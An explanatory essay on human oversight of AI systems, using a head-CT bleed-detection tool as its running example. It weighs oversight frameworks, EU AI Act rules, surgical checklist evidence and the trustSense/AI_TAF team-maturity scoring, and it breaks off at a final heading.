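# Team capability, ethics and collaboration in models of human oversight of AI

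## What human oversight is and where people enter a risk estimate

Human oversight of an AI system means that people deliberately monitor it and can intervene to reduce its risks. For example, a radiologist oversees a scan-reading program by checking its output, with the power to overrule it. A hospital safety officer who reviews a month of the program's errors and can suspend its use also oversees it. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight for high-risk systems, and several countries outside the EU have similar but less specific rules.

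Any risk estimate for an AI system under human oversight includes an explicit or implicit estimate of how often the overseers will miss a failure. That rate depends partly on equipment and procedure, and also on what the overseers know, whether they are willing to step in, how much time and authority they have, and how well they work with others overseeing the same system.

### Monitoring and intervening

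The framework for human oversight of AI in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) came out of a week-long meeting of specialists in computer science, psychology, philosophy and law at Schloss Dagstuhl, Germany, in the summer of 2025. It defines oversight as a deliberate human activity that aims to sufficiently mitigate the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and they intervene when professional judgment, established criteria or the law calls for it. Oversight is effective to the extent that it makes harm less likely and less severe.

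"Deliberate" means an organisation has given particular people the job of oversight and trained them for it, so an ordinary user who happens to notice an error is not an overseer. But one person can hold both roles, as when a radiologist uses a diagnostic tool and also has the duty of catching its mistakes.

Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a signal detection task, a psychology term for picking out meaningful cues from irrelevant ones. A cue may sit in another computer system and never reach the overseer, or it may arrive too late. The overseer may also fail to notice a cue because of a bad display, flagging attention or poor training, or may notice it and misread it.

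Intervention requires a person able to act and an action worth taking. The framework divides ability into authority, skill, willingness, a correct picture of the situation, and coordination with other overseers. Even when an overseer is fully able to act, stopping the system may cost too much, take too long, or do more damage than the failure would.

The same framework allows for more and less ambitious kinds of oversight. In a handover, people take control when the AI system fails or reaches the edge of its competence. Error detection is more demanding, since people have to recognise a bad output and decide whether to override it. The most demanding aim is what Gaube and colleagues call synergy, where overseers correct bad outputs and leave good ones unchanged, so that people and the AI system together do better than either would alone.

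### Who oversees a head-scan tool

Gaube and colleagues separate a task layer from an oversight layer. The task layer includes the work, the AI system, the people who use it and the organisation around them. The oversight layer includes the people who watch that work, any tools that help them, and the rules they work under. Overseers monitor the task layer, assess the risk, decide what to do, intervene, and check what their intervention changed.

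The oversight layer usually needs several sub-layers. Real-time oversight deals with single outputs before they cause harm. Systemic oversight deals with patterns across many outputs by changing the AI system or the way people use it. Compliance oversight enforces regulations and contracts.

One worked example is a tool that looks for bleeding in CT scans of the head. It highlights suspect regions, gives a probability of bleeding, and moves suspicious scans up the radiologists' worklist.

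| Layer | Overseers | What they watch | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The radiologists who report on the scans | The tool's flags and confidence scores, compared with the image and the patient's history | Override the tool, look again, ask for a second opinion, alert the stroke team or the surgeons |
| Systemic | Senior radiologists, clinical safety and quality staff, system designers | Alert rates, clusters of overrides, incident reports, slower processing | Retrain the model, change protocols or staff training, restrict or suspend the tool |
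| Compliance | Compliance officers, regulators, accreditation bodies | Audit findings, adverse-event notices, signs of use beyond the approved purpose | Order retraining, limit deployment, withdraw certification |

Suppose the hospital buys a new scanner and the tool, which learned from a different kind of image, starts to miss small bleeds. The radiologist on duty finds one such bleed, corrects the report and treats the patient as urgent. Real-time oversight has worked, but nobody can tell from one scan whether the tool made an isolated mistake or has become worse at its job. To find out and act on it, the radiologists have to record their corrections, and somebody senior with the authority to restrict the tool has to review them. If this doesn't happen, the hospital could use a faulty tool for months, even if every radiologist is excellent. Gaube and colleagues list incomplete logging,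 late recognition of a systemic failure and diffusion of responsibility among the ways this process can fail.

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) defines oversight more narrowly. It requires at least one person who supervises the system, typically with authority to influence it, but does not count performance monitoring or engineering decisions as oversight, even when the same person does them. This definition would exclude much of the systemic row in the table. The wider definition is more useful for a risk estimate, because a failure that one radiologist after another misses may still show up in the monthly figures.

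### Human, technical and organisational factors

Whether overseers catch a failure depends on three groups of factors. Human factors are the overseers' knowledge, skills, motivation and behaviour, both individually and as a team. Technical factors include the AI system's reliability and the displays, warnings and explanations it gives overseers. Organisational factors are the time, staffing, authority, reporting lines and culture that overseers work with.

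In *Challenges of Human Oversight*, a Dagstuhl seminar report, Langer, Dachselt and colleagues count collaboration between overseers as a human factor, alongside training, workload and cognitive bias. One of the seminar's working groups cautioned that training and organisational conditions are not themselves oversight, although oversight cannot be effective without them.

The groups overlap. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking, depends on the system as well as the person. Sterz and colleagues point out that it is especially likely when the system is reliable, because people then have good reason to turn their attention to other tasks. If nothing bad happens for a while, they can learn to be careless. The organisation also contributes in the head-CT example, since Gaube and colleagues list time pressure among the conditions under which radiologists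 may rely on the tool too heavily.

Safety culture is an organisational factor, meaning the shared habits and expectations about safety in an organisation, including whether people speak up. *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (2020) defines it more formally as a consensus that supplies written and unwritten rules for safety decisions under fundamental uncertainty. In that paper, safety culture varies by type of product, so car engineers accept more deaths per kilometre than aircraft designers do. The unwritten rules matter for oversight. A hospital's manual may require radiologists to report every disagreement with the tool, while everybody on the night shift knows that such reports annoy the head of department. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, a study of lessons from industrial disasters, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) name cultures of "no bad news" among the preconditions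 of disaster they see in the technology industry.

### Readiness, ethics and collaboration as properties of overseers

Words such as "ready" and "ethical" are too loose for a risk estimate unless they refer to something that overseers have or lack. Sterz and colleagues supply a way to pin them down. An overseer is effective, in their account, if and only if four conditions hold:

- causal power: the overseer can change what the system does, or at least what follows from it;
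- epistemic access: the overseer knows enough to recognise the risk and choose a remedy;
- self-control: the overseer can keep paying attention, make a decision and carry it out;
- fitting intentions: the overseer wants to reduce the risk, with due regard to other people's interests.

Each condition can be met to different degrees, and how much is enough depends on the setting. Competence is not on the list because it works through the other conditions. A competent person is more likely to know what is going on and to use the available controls well.

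Team readiness means having the skill, staffing, authority and practice to act when a system fails. It is mostly causal power and epistemic access, held by a group instead of one person, and it involves both human and organisational factors. A team is not ready if, for example, its skilled radiologist has no authority to suspend the AI tool and nobody to call at night.

Ethics enters in at least two places, most obviously through the overseer's intentions. Sterz and colleagues imagine a racist who oversees a university admissions system and overwrites outputs that rank people of colour highly. This overseer has power, knowledge and self-control, but the oversight is useless against discrimination. A more ordinary case is the personnel manager who must keep an AI hiring tool fair and invite only the best candidates. These duties conflict if the only remedy for unfairness is to invite people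 who look weaker on paper. Ethics also enters through knowledge, because people who lack the relevant social or moral understanding cannot see some risks. Without that understanding, even a well-meaning overseer will approve a discriminatory output without recognising it as one.

Cross-functional collaboration is joint work on one AI system by different departments, such as engineering, law, security and operations. In the head-CT example, radiologists, the IT department, the vendor and the hospital's leadership must all take part to fix a recurring error. Adding people does not always improve oversight. When Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to a hiring system, they found a risk that responsibility would diffuse across two formally designated overseers, because each could leave the job to the other.

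### The basic loss identity

A simple formula shows where all this enters a risk estimate:

**expected loss per output = probability of failure × miss probability × severity**

The probability of failure is the chance that the AI system produces a harmful output. The miss probability is the chance that the overseers do not catch a failure when one occurs. Severity is the size of the loss from a missed failure, measured in money, injuries or another suitable unit.

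If an AI system fails on 2% of its outputs, 1,000 outputs will contain about 20 failures. A team of overseers with a miss probability of 0.1 will let through about 2 of them, while a team with a miss probability of 0.4 will let through about 8. The system and the harm from each failure are the same in both cases, but the second team's expected loss is four times the first team's.

Human factors act mainly on this middle term. To catch a failure, somebody must notice it and then do something effective about it, so that

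**miss probability = 1 − (chance of noticing × chance of effective action once noticed)**

A team that notices 90% of failures and stops every one it notices has a miss probability of 0.1. If a second team also notices 90% but stops only two-thirds of those, because its members lack authority or fear the consequences of overriding the machine, its miss probability is 1 − (0.9 × 2/3), or 0.4. Training in error detection would do little for the second team, because it already notices most of the failures it doesn't stop.

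People also affect the other terms. Systemic overseers lower the probability of failure when they have a model retrained, and a quick response can limit the severity of a failure that gets through. A gain in one term can also be offset by a loss in another. If a new version of the system fails on 1% of outputs instead of 2%, but its overseers trust it so much that their miss probability doubles from 0.1 to 0.2, then 2 failures per 1,000 outputs still get through. These figures are illustrative, but automation bias is a reason to expect some effect of this kind.

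An average miss probability can also be low even when overseers miss the failures that matter most. Suppose 18 of the 20 failures are trivial and 2 are grave, and the overseers catch all the trivial ones but neither of the grave ones. Their miss probability is 2 in 20, the same 0.1 as before, but both grave failures have reached people. An analyst who has reason to suspect this pattern should apply the formula to each kind of failure separately and add the results.

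Finally, the formula has no term for false alarms. Overseers who reject every output have a miss probability of zero, but they make the system useless. Both Sterz and colleagues and Gaube and colleagues warn that people sometimes override correct outputs or add biases of their own. A full estimate has to include the losses that oversight causes in these ways.

### The dispute about people and numbers

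Some think oversight can be specified as a list of required steps. Others think the steps work only if the team is capable, and still others doubt that a team's qualities can be given numbers at all. In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) give sample items for such a list, including adequate training and a stop button, but warn that an organisation could satisfy it without effective oversight. Kioskli, Fotis and colleagues (2025) are optimistic about measurement, and in *trustSense* they use a questionnaire to rate how mature an organisation's oversight is.

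Kroll and colleagues come closest to rejecting the arithmetic of risk estimates. In their view, safety emerges from how people, machines, incentives and organisations interact, and accidents can happen even when every component meets its specification. They criticise analysts who multiply the failure probabilities of components, often accepting the manufacturer's claims, and then ignore the risk because the result is small.

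## What checklists and written rules achieve on their own

Written rules on AI oversight apply to people as well as machines, but an inspector can check little beyond documents, courses and job descriptions. There is little direct evidence on whether such rules reduce harm from AI systems. The evidence from surgery is better, because thousands of hospitals adopted a short safety checklist within a few years and researchers counted deaths before and after.

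### What the rules ask of overseers

Three articles of the EU's AI Act deal with the people around an AI system. Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use a high-risk system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act applies to providers, the companies that develop a high-risk system or sell it under their own name. They must design it so that overseers can understand its limits, interpret its output, override it, stop it, and stay aware of automation bias. A stricter rule applies to systems that use faces or other biometric data to identify people at a distance. With some exceptions, nobody may act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it.

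Article 4 concerns AI literacy, the general knowledge that staff need to use AI systems sensibly. It isn't limited to high-risk systems.

In 2026 the EU weakened the literacy duty and postponed the other two. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), or Digital Omnibus on AI, rewrote Article 4, which had required providers and deployers to ensure that their staff were AI-literate. They now have to take measures that support the development of literacy, but need not "guarantee any specific level of AI literacy of any individual". The reasons given in the recitals are that a strict duty did not suit every kind of organisation and was a burden on smaller firms. A hospital could now arguably comply by running a suitable course, even if some of its radiologists learn little from it.

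The Omnibus delayed Articles 14 and 26 without changing their wording. It came into force on 27 July 2026. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, lawmakers hurried it through to beat the original deadline of 2 August. The high-risk duties now start on 2 December 2027 for systems the Act lists by use, such as hiring tools. They start on 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, which would normally include a head-scan tool sold as a medical device.

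For some of these products, the European Commission can also limit Article 14 where product law already gives equal protection. It has until 2 August 2027 to specify these cases. This power does not cover Article 26, so a hospital would still have to appoint competent overseers with real authority. Until December 2027, however, Article 4 is the only one of the three that is binding. It has applied since February 2025, according to a timeline from FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation.

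Two voluntary texts go further into how teams work. Govern 3.1 of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's AI Risk Management Framework (2023) calls for a diverse team to inform decisions about AI risk, where diversity includes disciplines, experience and expertise as well as demographics. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) calls for developers of the most advanced models to promote a healthy risk culture. It lists signs of such a culture, including leaders who set the tone, staff who can challenge decisions, and anonymous surveys in which staff report that they feel able to raise concerns.

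An organisation can document part of what each rule asks:

| Rule | Easy to document | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 4 | Courses offered and attendance | Whether staff learned anything useful |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Stop and override controls, warnings about automation bias | Whether overseers use the controls in time |
| AI Act, Article 26 | Names, qualifications, written authority | Whether overseers have enough time, and whether colleagues accept their decisions |
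| NIST, Govern 3.1 | The disciplines and backgrounds of team members | Whether an objection from one of them changes a decision |
| Code of practice, risk culture | Whistleblower policy, notices to staff, survey results | Whether people speak up when it is costly |

Most of the factors that determine the miss probability are in the right-hand column. Sterz and colleagues set out four conditions for effective oversight. Articles 14 and 26 deal fairly directly with two of them, the overseer's power and knowledge, and the clause on automation bias touches on a third, self-control. Neither article deals with the fourth, which is what the overseer wants to achieve.

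### How AI developers' own documents score

The largest AI developers also write rules for themselves. At the AI Seoul Summit in 2024, a group of companies promised to publish safety frameworks that set out how they will manage catastrophic risks from their most advanced models. Four researchers have since rated the twelve published frameworks, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft.

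The assessment used 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and risk governance. On each criterion, a framework can score from 0%, if it does not mention the matter, to 100%, if its coverage is exemplary. A score of 50% means decent information with important gaps. Firm promises score higher than discretionary ones, so "we will" scores higher than "we may consider". One researcher did the initial scoring of the governance criteria, another scored the rest, and two more checked all the scores for consistency.

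The overall scores range from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Governance scores range from 7% to 49%, with the same two companies lowest and highest, and have a median of 20%. A company that matched the best governance commitment among the twelve on each criterion would score 75%, the highest such figure among the four groups. Good written practices therefore exist, but few companies have adopted them.

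The governance group covers decision-making roles, internal oversight, transparency and auditing as well as culture, so a governance score of 20% does not measure culture alone. The researchers deliberately chose an ambitious standard, and they say low scores may be natural in such a young field.

The rating assesses what a company writes, so a developer with careful staff will score badly if its document is thin, and a good document will score well even if nobody follows it. xAI's framework, for example, promised to share evaluation results, but the company released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the usual report on a model's properties and tests. A company can also earn marks for promising outside audits, even if it then chooses auditors who lack expertise or independence.

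Scorecards that count different evidence produce different rankings. The researchers gave Meta 21% overall and Google DeepMind 20%, while another scorecard, AI Lab Watch, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta only 5%. The researchers attribute the difference to their focus on explicit commitments, where other scorecards also consider things like safety research. They also disclose a possible conflict of interest, because an organisation involved in the rating had helped G42, the company in third place, to write its framework. Companies also revise their frameworks. Anthropic's score is for a version from May 2025, which it replaced in February 2026.

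None of this gives an analyst a reason to assign a lower miss probability to the company that scored 49% than to the one that scored 20%. The analyst would need evidence that companies with better documents have fewer failures or catch more of them, and the rating includes no such evidence.

### A checklist in surgery

The World Health Organization's surgical safety checklist has 19 items, which the operating team goes through aloud, some before the anaesthetic, some before the first cut, and the rest before the patient leaves the room. Some items are simple checks, such as whether the patient has had antibiotics within the past hour and whether the sponge count is complete. Others make people talk to each other. Team members introduce themselves by name and role, the surgeon describes what could go wrong, and the anaesthetist and nurses raise their own concerns.

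Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, tested a checklist in eight hospitals in cities including Seattle, London, New Delhi and Ifakara, Tanzania. They followed 3,733 patients before the hospitals introduced the checklist and 3,955 afterwards. The share of patients who died in hospital fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the share with a major complication fell from 11.0% to 7.0%. Deaths fell from 2.1% to 1.0% in the four hospitals in poorer countries, and from 0.9% to 0.6% in the four in rich countries, where the change could be due to chance.

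Haynes and colleagues tested a checklist together with team briefings and debriefings, which all eight hospitals had to start holding. None of the hospitals had held formal team briefings before the study. The researchers could not measure how faithfully staff carried out the briefings and debriefings.

Results from individual hospitals suggest that the programme may have worked in more than one way. In one of the poorer hospitals, the share of patients needing antibiotics who received them correctly rose from 30% to 96%, and wound infections fell from 20.5% to 3.6%. The checklist most likely worked there by getting staff to do something they had been neglecting. In one of the richer hospitals, staff carried out all six of the safety steps that the researchers tracked for 94% of patients both before and after the programme, yet complications fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. Better communication could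 explain this drop, but so could chance or some other change at the hospital.

Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, studied the adoption of checklists across a whole province. From July 2010 the Ontario government required hospitals to report publicly how often they used one. The researchers compared the three months before and the three months after the introduction at each of 101 hospitals, covering more than 200,000 operations. The death rate fell from 0.71% to 0.65% and the complication rate from 3.86% to 3.82%, but neither change was statistically significant. The odds of death could have fallen by as much as 20%, so the result is consistent with a modest benefit but not with anything close to the near-halving in the earlier study.

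Ontario's hospitals reported using the checklist in at least 98% of operations after June 2010. The province did not require formal team training, but 97 of the 101 hospitals ran some special intervention or educational programme, so Ontario is not a pure case of a checklist without training. These programmes varied and were not standardised.

The Veterans Health Administration (VHA), which runs hospitals for US military veterans, trained its surgical teams directly. After two months of preparation, a hospital closed its operating room for a day so that surgeons, anaesthetists, nurses and technicians could train together. The trainers used methods from aviation to teach them to challenge each other over safety risks and to hold briefings and debriefings using a checklist. Telephone coaching continued for a year.

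*Association Between Implementation of a Medical Team Training Program and Surgical Mortality* (Neily, Mills and colleagues, 2010) compared 74 VHA hospitals that had received this training with 34 that were still waiting for it. Deaths fell by 18% in the trained hospitals and by 7% in the others. Each additional three months in the programme was associated with 0.5 fewer deaths per 1,000 operations.

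| Study | What was new | Deaths before | Deaths after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haynes and colleagues, 8 hospitals | Checklist and team briefings | 1.5% | 0.8% |
| Urbach and colleagues, 101 hospitals | Checklist, with no required team training | 0.71% | 0.65% |
| Neily and colleagues, 74 trained hospitals | Team training, briefings and checklists | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Neily and colleagues, 34 waiting hospitals | No programme yet | 1.5% | 1.4% |

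Only the changes in death rates within each study are informative. The rates can't be compared between studies because Ontario's figures include day surgery, and about a fifth of its operations were on eyes, while the VHA figures cover major surgery.

### Why the surgical results differ

One explanation is teamwork. Urbach and colleagues note that, apart from the eight-hospital study, the studies with large effects either combined a checklist with extensive team training or used a much longer checklist that covered the whole hospital stay. Neily and colleagues, quoted in the trade publication Cardiovascular Business, similarly argue that briefings demand more active participation than a checklist sometimes gets by itself. Hospitals told them about specific harms that staff had avoided because of a briefing.

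Several people from the eight-hospital study, including Haynes, later helped design a twelve-part checklist programme for South Carolina. They explain in *Proceedings from the 10th Annual Conference on the Science of Dissemination* that they did so because a checklist works only if surgical teams change their behaviour.

Another possibility is that Ontario had less room to improve. *World Health Organization (WHO) surgical safety checklist implementation*, a study of a large hospital in Chile, found that the odds of dying were almost 30% lower after the checklist came in, and suggests that checklists may help most where care still falls short. The difference between rich and poor countries in the eight-hospital study fits this explanation. But there was plenty of room to improve among Ontario's emergency patients, and their death rate fell only from 4.5% to 4.1%, again not a significant change.

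Ontario's staff may not have really used the checklist. Leape, of the Harvard School of Public Health, doubted the hospitals' compliance figures in an editorial, according to The Hospitalist's *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely*. Urbach and colleagues mention a Dutch hospital where staff fully completed the checklist for only 39% of operations after it became compulsory. Deaths there fell only among patients whose checklist was complete.

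That may be misleading as evidence for proper use, because a team that rushes a dying patient into surgery is more likely to skip items, and the patient is more likely to die whether or not the team skips them. The same problem affects *Adherence to the cardiac surgery checklist decreased mortality at a teaching hospital*, which links use of a heart-surgery checklist to 62% fewer deaths.

The eight-hospital study may also have overstated the benefit. It had no control group, and staff knew that researchers were studying them, which can itself improve performance. Haynes and colleagues reply that results did not differ when an observer was in the room, and that less than a year is too short for a general trend to reduce deaths so much. The point about observers is only partly convincing, because staff knew about the study even when no observer was present.

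The VHA study had a control group, but the trained hospitals started with a higher death rate than the others, 17 per 1,000 operations against 15, and both groups ended at 14. Hospitals with unusually bad figures in one year tend to do better the next, with or without training. The order of training was also not random. Paddock, who summarised the study for the website Medical News Today, raises the possibility that the neediest hospitals went first. The trainers did not have the death rates when they set the order, but they asked regional directors to rank time slots by their hospitals' readiness, and readier hospitals might have improved even without training.

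Neily and colleagues tried to correct for this by matching hospitals with similar starting points, and still found that the decline was about 50% greater in the trained group. Matching cannot correct for unrecorded differences between hospitals, such as an energetic head of surgery.

Team training has also had disappointing results. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 studies of the checklist, includes a US study by Tillman and colleagues of 6,935 patients who had surgery before or after a programme of team training, monitoring and coaching. The death rate was 0.9% before the programme and 1.0% after it. Wound infections after bowel surgery fell from 24.1% to 11.5%, but infections overall barely changed. There were fewer than a hundred deaths, too few to rule out a moderate effect on mortality.

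These studies are good evidence that a mandate and high reported compliance do not guarantee a large benefit. The evidence that the benefit depends on teamwork is weaker. Testing that would require randomly assigning some hospitals the checklist alone and others the checklist with team training, and none of these studies did so. The VHA programme combined team training with checklists, so its better result can't be credited to training alone.

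### From operating rooms to AI oversight

The surgical lesson about compliance figures is the easiest to apply to AI oversight. Ontario's hospitals reported near-universal use of a checklist, but deaths did not clearly change, so a hospital's completed forms under Article 26 are weak evidence that its radiologists catch the head-scan tool's mistakes. The surgical evidence does not support lowering the miss probability because the paperwork is complete.

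Checklists are more promising for steps that people know how to do but sometimes leave out, like giving the antibiotics. AI oversight requires such steps, including confirming that the tool is running the approved version, that it is recording radiologists' corrections, and that someone with authority to suspend it is on call. A checklist could well get people to do these checks more often, though the surgical studies did not test this.

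A fall of nearly half in surgical deaths doesn't justify halving the miss probability in a model of AI oversight. Antibiotics before an operation prevent infections, so they lower the probability of failure but don't change the chance of catching a failure that has already occurred.

The teams also work differently. A surgical team is in one room with one patient and can stop to talk before the first cut. The people who oversee the head-scan tool work in radiology, the IT department, the hospital's safety office and at the vendor, and may never all meet. The radiologist reads one scan after another, so a formal pause before each would take a lot of time, and people would probably soon go through it without thinking.

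Surgical hazards are also fairly stable, while an AI system can start to fail in a new way after an update or, as in the earlier example, when the hospital buys a new scanner. A checklist can include only the failures its designers thought of. Surgeons find out within weeks whether a patient has died, but a bleed that both the tool and the radiologist missed may never be recorded as an AI failure. This makes it harder to learn whether an oversight checklist works.

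In *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI* (2020), Madaio, Stark and colleagues designed a fairness checklist with 48 AI practitioners. The practitioners said that fairness work in their teams was often ad hoc and depended on individual advocates, who raised problems because they cared about them. They thought a checklist could give these advocates a formal process to point to, so that a fairness review would no longer depend on one person's persistence.

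The practitioners also worried that teams would treat the checklist as a box-ticking exercise. They expected it to be useful only if it fitted the way a team already worked, and if the organisation gave people time for it and backed them when it turned up a problem that might delay a product. The checklist may help people notice an unfair output, but the organisation largely determines whether they can do anything about it. Madaio and colleagues did not measure whether teams that used the checklist built fairer systems.

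## Maturity questionnaires that adjust an AI risk score

A maturity questionnaire covers how skilled a team's members are, how seriously they take ethical duties and whether they share what they know, whereas a checklist shows whether people carried out particular steps. An analyst turns the questionnaire answers into a maturity score, which rates how developed the team's practices are, and uses it to raise or lower the AI system's risk rating.

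The Dutch company trustilio has built a method of this kind. Kioskli and colleagues describe its questionnaire, trustSense. *AI_TAF* (Seralidou, Kioskli and colleagues, 2025) sets out a risk framework that uses the questionnaire score. Everyone who wrote the two papers works for the company, so their favourable results are not independent.

### What trustSense covers

trustSense has one questionnaire for technical teams, who build and maintain an AI system, one for professionals who use its output, and one for cybersecurity staff. With a fourth, investigators rate how sophisticated the likely attackers are. For the head-scan tool, radiologists would fill in the version for users.

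A team of up to about eight people discusses the questions, and its manager submits one agreed set of answers. In a larger team, each member answers anonymously through a shared link and the software averages the results. To protect privacy, the server keeps only a running total and a count, so nobody can find out later how far the members disagreed. A team in which half the members score 5 and half score 1 gets the same average as a team in which everybody scores 3, even though the split probably indicates a problem that someone should look into.

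The questions cover thirteen dimensions, which fall roughly into three groups:

| Group | Dimensions |
|---|---|
| Competence | Technical proficiency, threat awareness, problem-solving, adaptability, resilience |
| Ethics and compliance | Responsibility and ethics, integrity, policy adherence, privacy, motivation |
| Collaboration and support | Knowledge sharing, openness to outside feedback, access to resources and expertise |

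Only technical proficiency differs between the three team questionnaires. For users, it means interpreting outputs critically and recognising bias, which is close to what a radiologist needs to catch a mistake. "Responsibility and ethics" means the team as a whole follows ethical principles and accepts accountability. None of the thirteen dimensions measures how many failures the team caught or missed.

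All the dimensions in trustSense have equal weight. Kioskli and colleagues chose this to keep the score transparent and avoid subjective bias, and they suggest that organisations could later give more weight to a dimension such as ethics or resilience. In AI_TAF, a risk manager scores the team's agreement with a set of statements, and each dimension is already weighted by its relevance to the organisation. The same team could therefore get different scores from trustSense and AI_TAF's own procedure.

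### How the team score changes a risk level

AI_TAF first rates the risk without considering the team. For each threat to the AI system, the assessor gives three ratings from 1 to 5 and multiplies them:

**risk index = threat × vulnerability × impact**

The threat rating depends on how often the threat occurs, from once in ten years (1) to twice a year (5). The vulnerability rating depends on how many of the available defences are missing. Impact is the damage to qualities such as fairness and robustness. The index determines the risk level, which is Low for 1–24, Medium for 25–50, High for 51–75 and Very High for 76–125.

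The team's maturity has five levels of its own: Low (1), Medium (2), Substantial (3), High (4) and Very High (5). It moves the risk level by one step:

**adjusted risk level = risk level − 1, if team maturity is Medium or higher**

**adjusted risk level = risk level + 1, if team maturity is below Medium**

The threshold for reducing the risk rating is generous. Seralidou and colleagues describe a Medium team as one with "significant gaps" and recommend intensive workshops for it, yet it gets the same reduction as a Very High team. Only the lowest of the five levels increases the rating. The rule has no neutral point, so even an average team changes the rating.

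Averaging adds to the problem because good scores in some dimensions can offset a failing score in another. Suppose a team scores 4 on twelve dimensions and 1 on responsibility and ethics. With equal weights, its average is 49/13, or about 3.8. If it also scores 1 on integrity and on knowledge sharing, the average falls to about 3.3, and the team still earns the reduction.

Giving ethics more weight would not help much. A team that scores 1 for ethics and 4 for everything else averages below 2 only if ethics makes up more than two-thirds of the total weight. A minimum score for each dimension would fit the account of Sterz and colleagues better than an average does, because in their account skill can't make up for bad intentions.

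### One chatbot with a strong and a weak administrator

Seralidou and colleagues illustrate the framework with a customer-service chatbot at a small online shop. One administrator runs it, and her maturity is rated High. The shop deals with Very High risks at once, postpones High risks until next year and accepts the rest.

The table applies the rule to five of the seven threats in the example, first with this administrator and then with a hypothetical one whose maturity is Low. A risk already at the top or bottom of the scale stays there if the rule would push it further.

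| Threat | Risk index | Level before adjustment | Strong administrator | Weak administrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulated inputs | 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 | Very High | High: next year | Very High: now |
| Poisoned training data | 5 × 4 × 4 = 80 | Very High | High: next year | Very High: now |
| Theft of the model by repeated queries | 2 × 4 × 4 = 32 | Medium | Low: accept | High: next year |
| Overload | 2 × 5 × 3 = 30 | Medium | Low: accept | High: next year |
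| Bias from training data | 1 × 5 × 4 = 20 | Low | Low: accept | Medium: accept |

With the strong administrator, the shop does nothing this year about any of these threats, including manipulated inputs, which have the worst possible index and against which the shop has none of the listed defences. The example gives no reason to think that even an excellent administrator could stop such attacks without any defences.

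The result is also sensitive to small changes in the ratings. The paper rates the chatbot's vulnerability to poisoned data as 3 in one table and 4 in another. At 3, the index is 60 and the level before adjustment is High. The adjusted level is Medium with the strong administrator, which the shop accepts, but Very High with the weak one, which the shop must deal with at once. The paper also labels the index of 32 for model theft as Very High, although 32 falls in its Medium band.

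AI_TAF has an optional further step for organisations with good information about attackers. The risk goes down one level if the team's maturity is higher than the attackers' sophistication, goes up one level if it is lower, and stays the same if they are equal. The formula starts from the original risk level, so this comparison replaces the first adjustment.

In the chatbot example, the attackers' sophistication is Very High. Administrators with High and Low maturity both fall below that level, so every risk rises one level in both cases. This brings manipulated inputs back to Very High, so the shop has to act, but the final ratings are identical for the two administrators despite their difference in maturity.

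### What the tests and the pilot found

Kioskli and colleagues first tested trustSense with software that submitted made-up answers for teams at different levels of maturity. Higher answers produced higher scores and more advanced advice. They preferred simulated answers to interviews because the process is repeatable and collects no personal data. The test is a reasonable check that the program works, but it can't show that a team with a high score is good at oversight.

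Kioskli and colleagues also report a pilot at a medium-sized European healthcare provider that used an AI diagnostic tool. The technical team scored 3.9 out of 5 and the cybersecurity team 3.5. The technical team was weaker on resilience and openness to outside feedback, and seemed to have had little practice with its contingency plans. The cybersecurity team was weaker on motivation, which the researchers put down to fatigue from its workload. Management responded with resilience workshops and mentoring between teams. Three months later, the teams rated themselves 0.3 to 0.4 points higher on their weaker dimensions.

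The paper does not give the number of participants. The pilot did not include the clinicians who used the diagnostic tool, although they were best placed to catch a wrong output before it affected a patient.

The improvement is hard to interpret because there was no comparison team, and unusually low scores tend to rise when people repeat a questionnaire. Staff had also just attended workshops on some of the subjects covered and may have felt obliged to give better answers. Kioskli and colleagues acknowledge that self-reported answers may be biased and that there is little evidence so far linking higher maturity to fewer incidents. They plan trials at several sites and want to compare the scores with incident logs.

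The improvement would not have changed the reduction under AI_TAF's rule, because both teams were already well above the threshold and would have earned one level before and after the workshops. The pilot better supports using trustSense to find out what a team needs than to adjust a risk score. Management learned that one team had not rehearsed its plans and that another was tired, and could act on both findings without using the formula.

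### Whether ratings can be multiplied

The ratings in AI_TAF are ordinal, meaning they show order but not distance. An impact of 4 is worse than an impact of 2, but not necessarily twice as bad. Seralidou and colleagues acknowledge this, saying that the index is only for comparing risks and setting priorities, and that an index of 80 does not mean an 80% probability. They also advise assessors to report the three ratings along with the index, because a frequent but minor threat can have the same index as a rare and serious one.

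But multiplying ordinal ratings can also put risks in the wrong order. For example, suppose two threats face a system with no defences, so vulnerability is 5 for both. One occurs twice a year and has an impact of 2, which gives 5 × 5 × 2 = 50, a Medium risk. The other occurs once every two years and has an impact of 4, which gives 3 × 5 × 4 = 60, a High risk.

Over four years, the first threat occurs eight times and the second twice. The second does more total harm only if each occurrence is more than four times as bad. If an impact of 4 means twice the harm of an impact of 2, the first threat does twice as much total harm but has the lower risk level. The impact scale consists of phrases such as "minimal impacts" and "substantial impacts", so an assessor can't tell which threat does more total harm.

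The one-level adjustment has a similar flaw. Seralidou and colleagues call it a heuristic and ask readers to think of it as a proportional reduction in risk, but the proportion varies a great deal. A strong team gets the same one-level reduction whatever its starting index, yet moving from Very High to High requires a fall of at least 40% from an index of 125 and only about 1% from an index of 76.

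### Replacing impressions with observable factors

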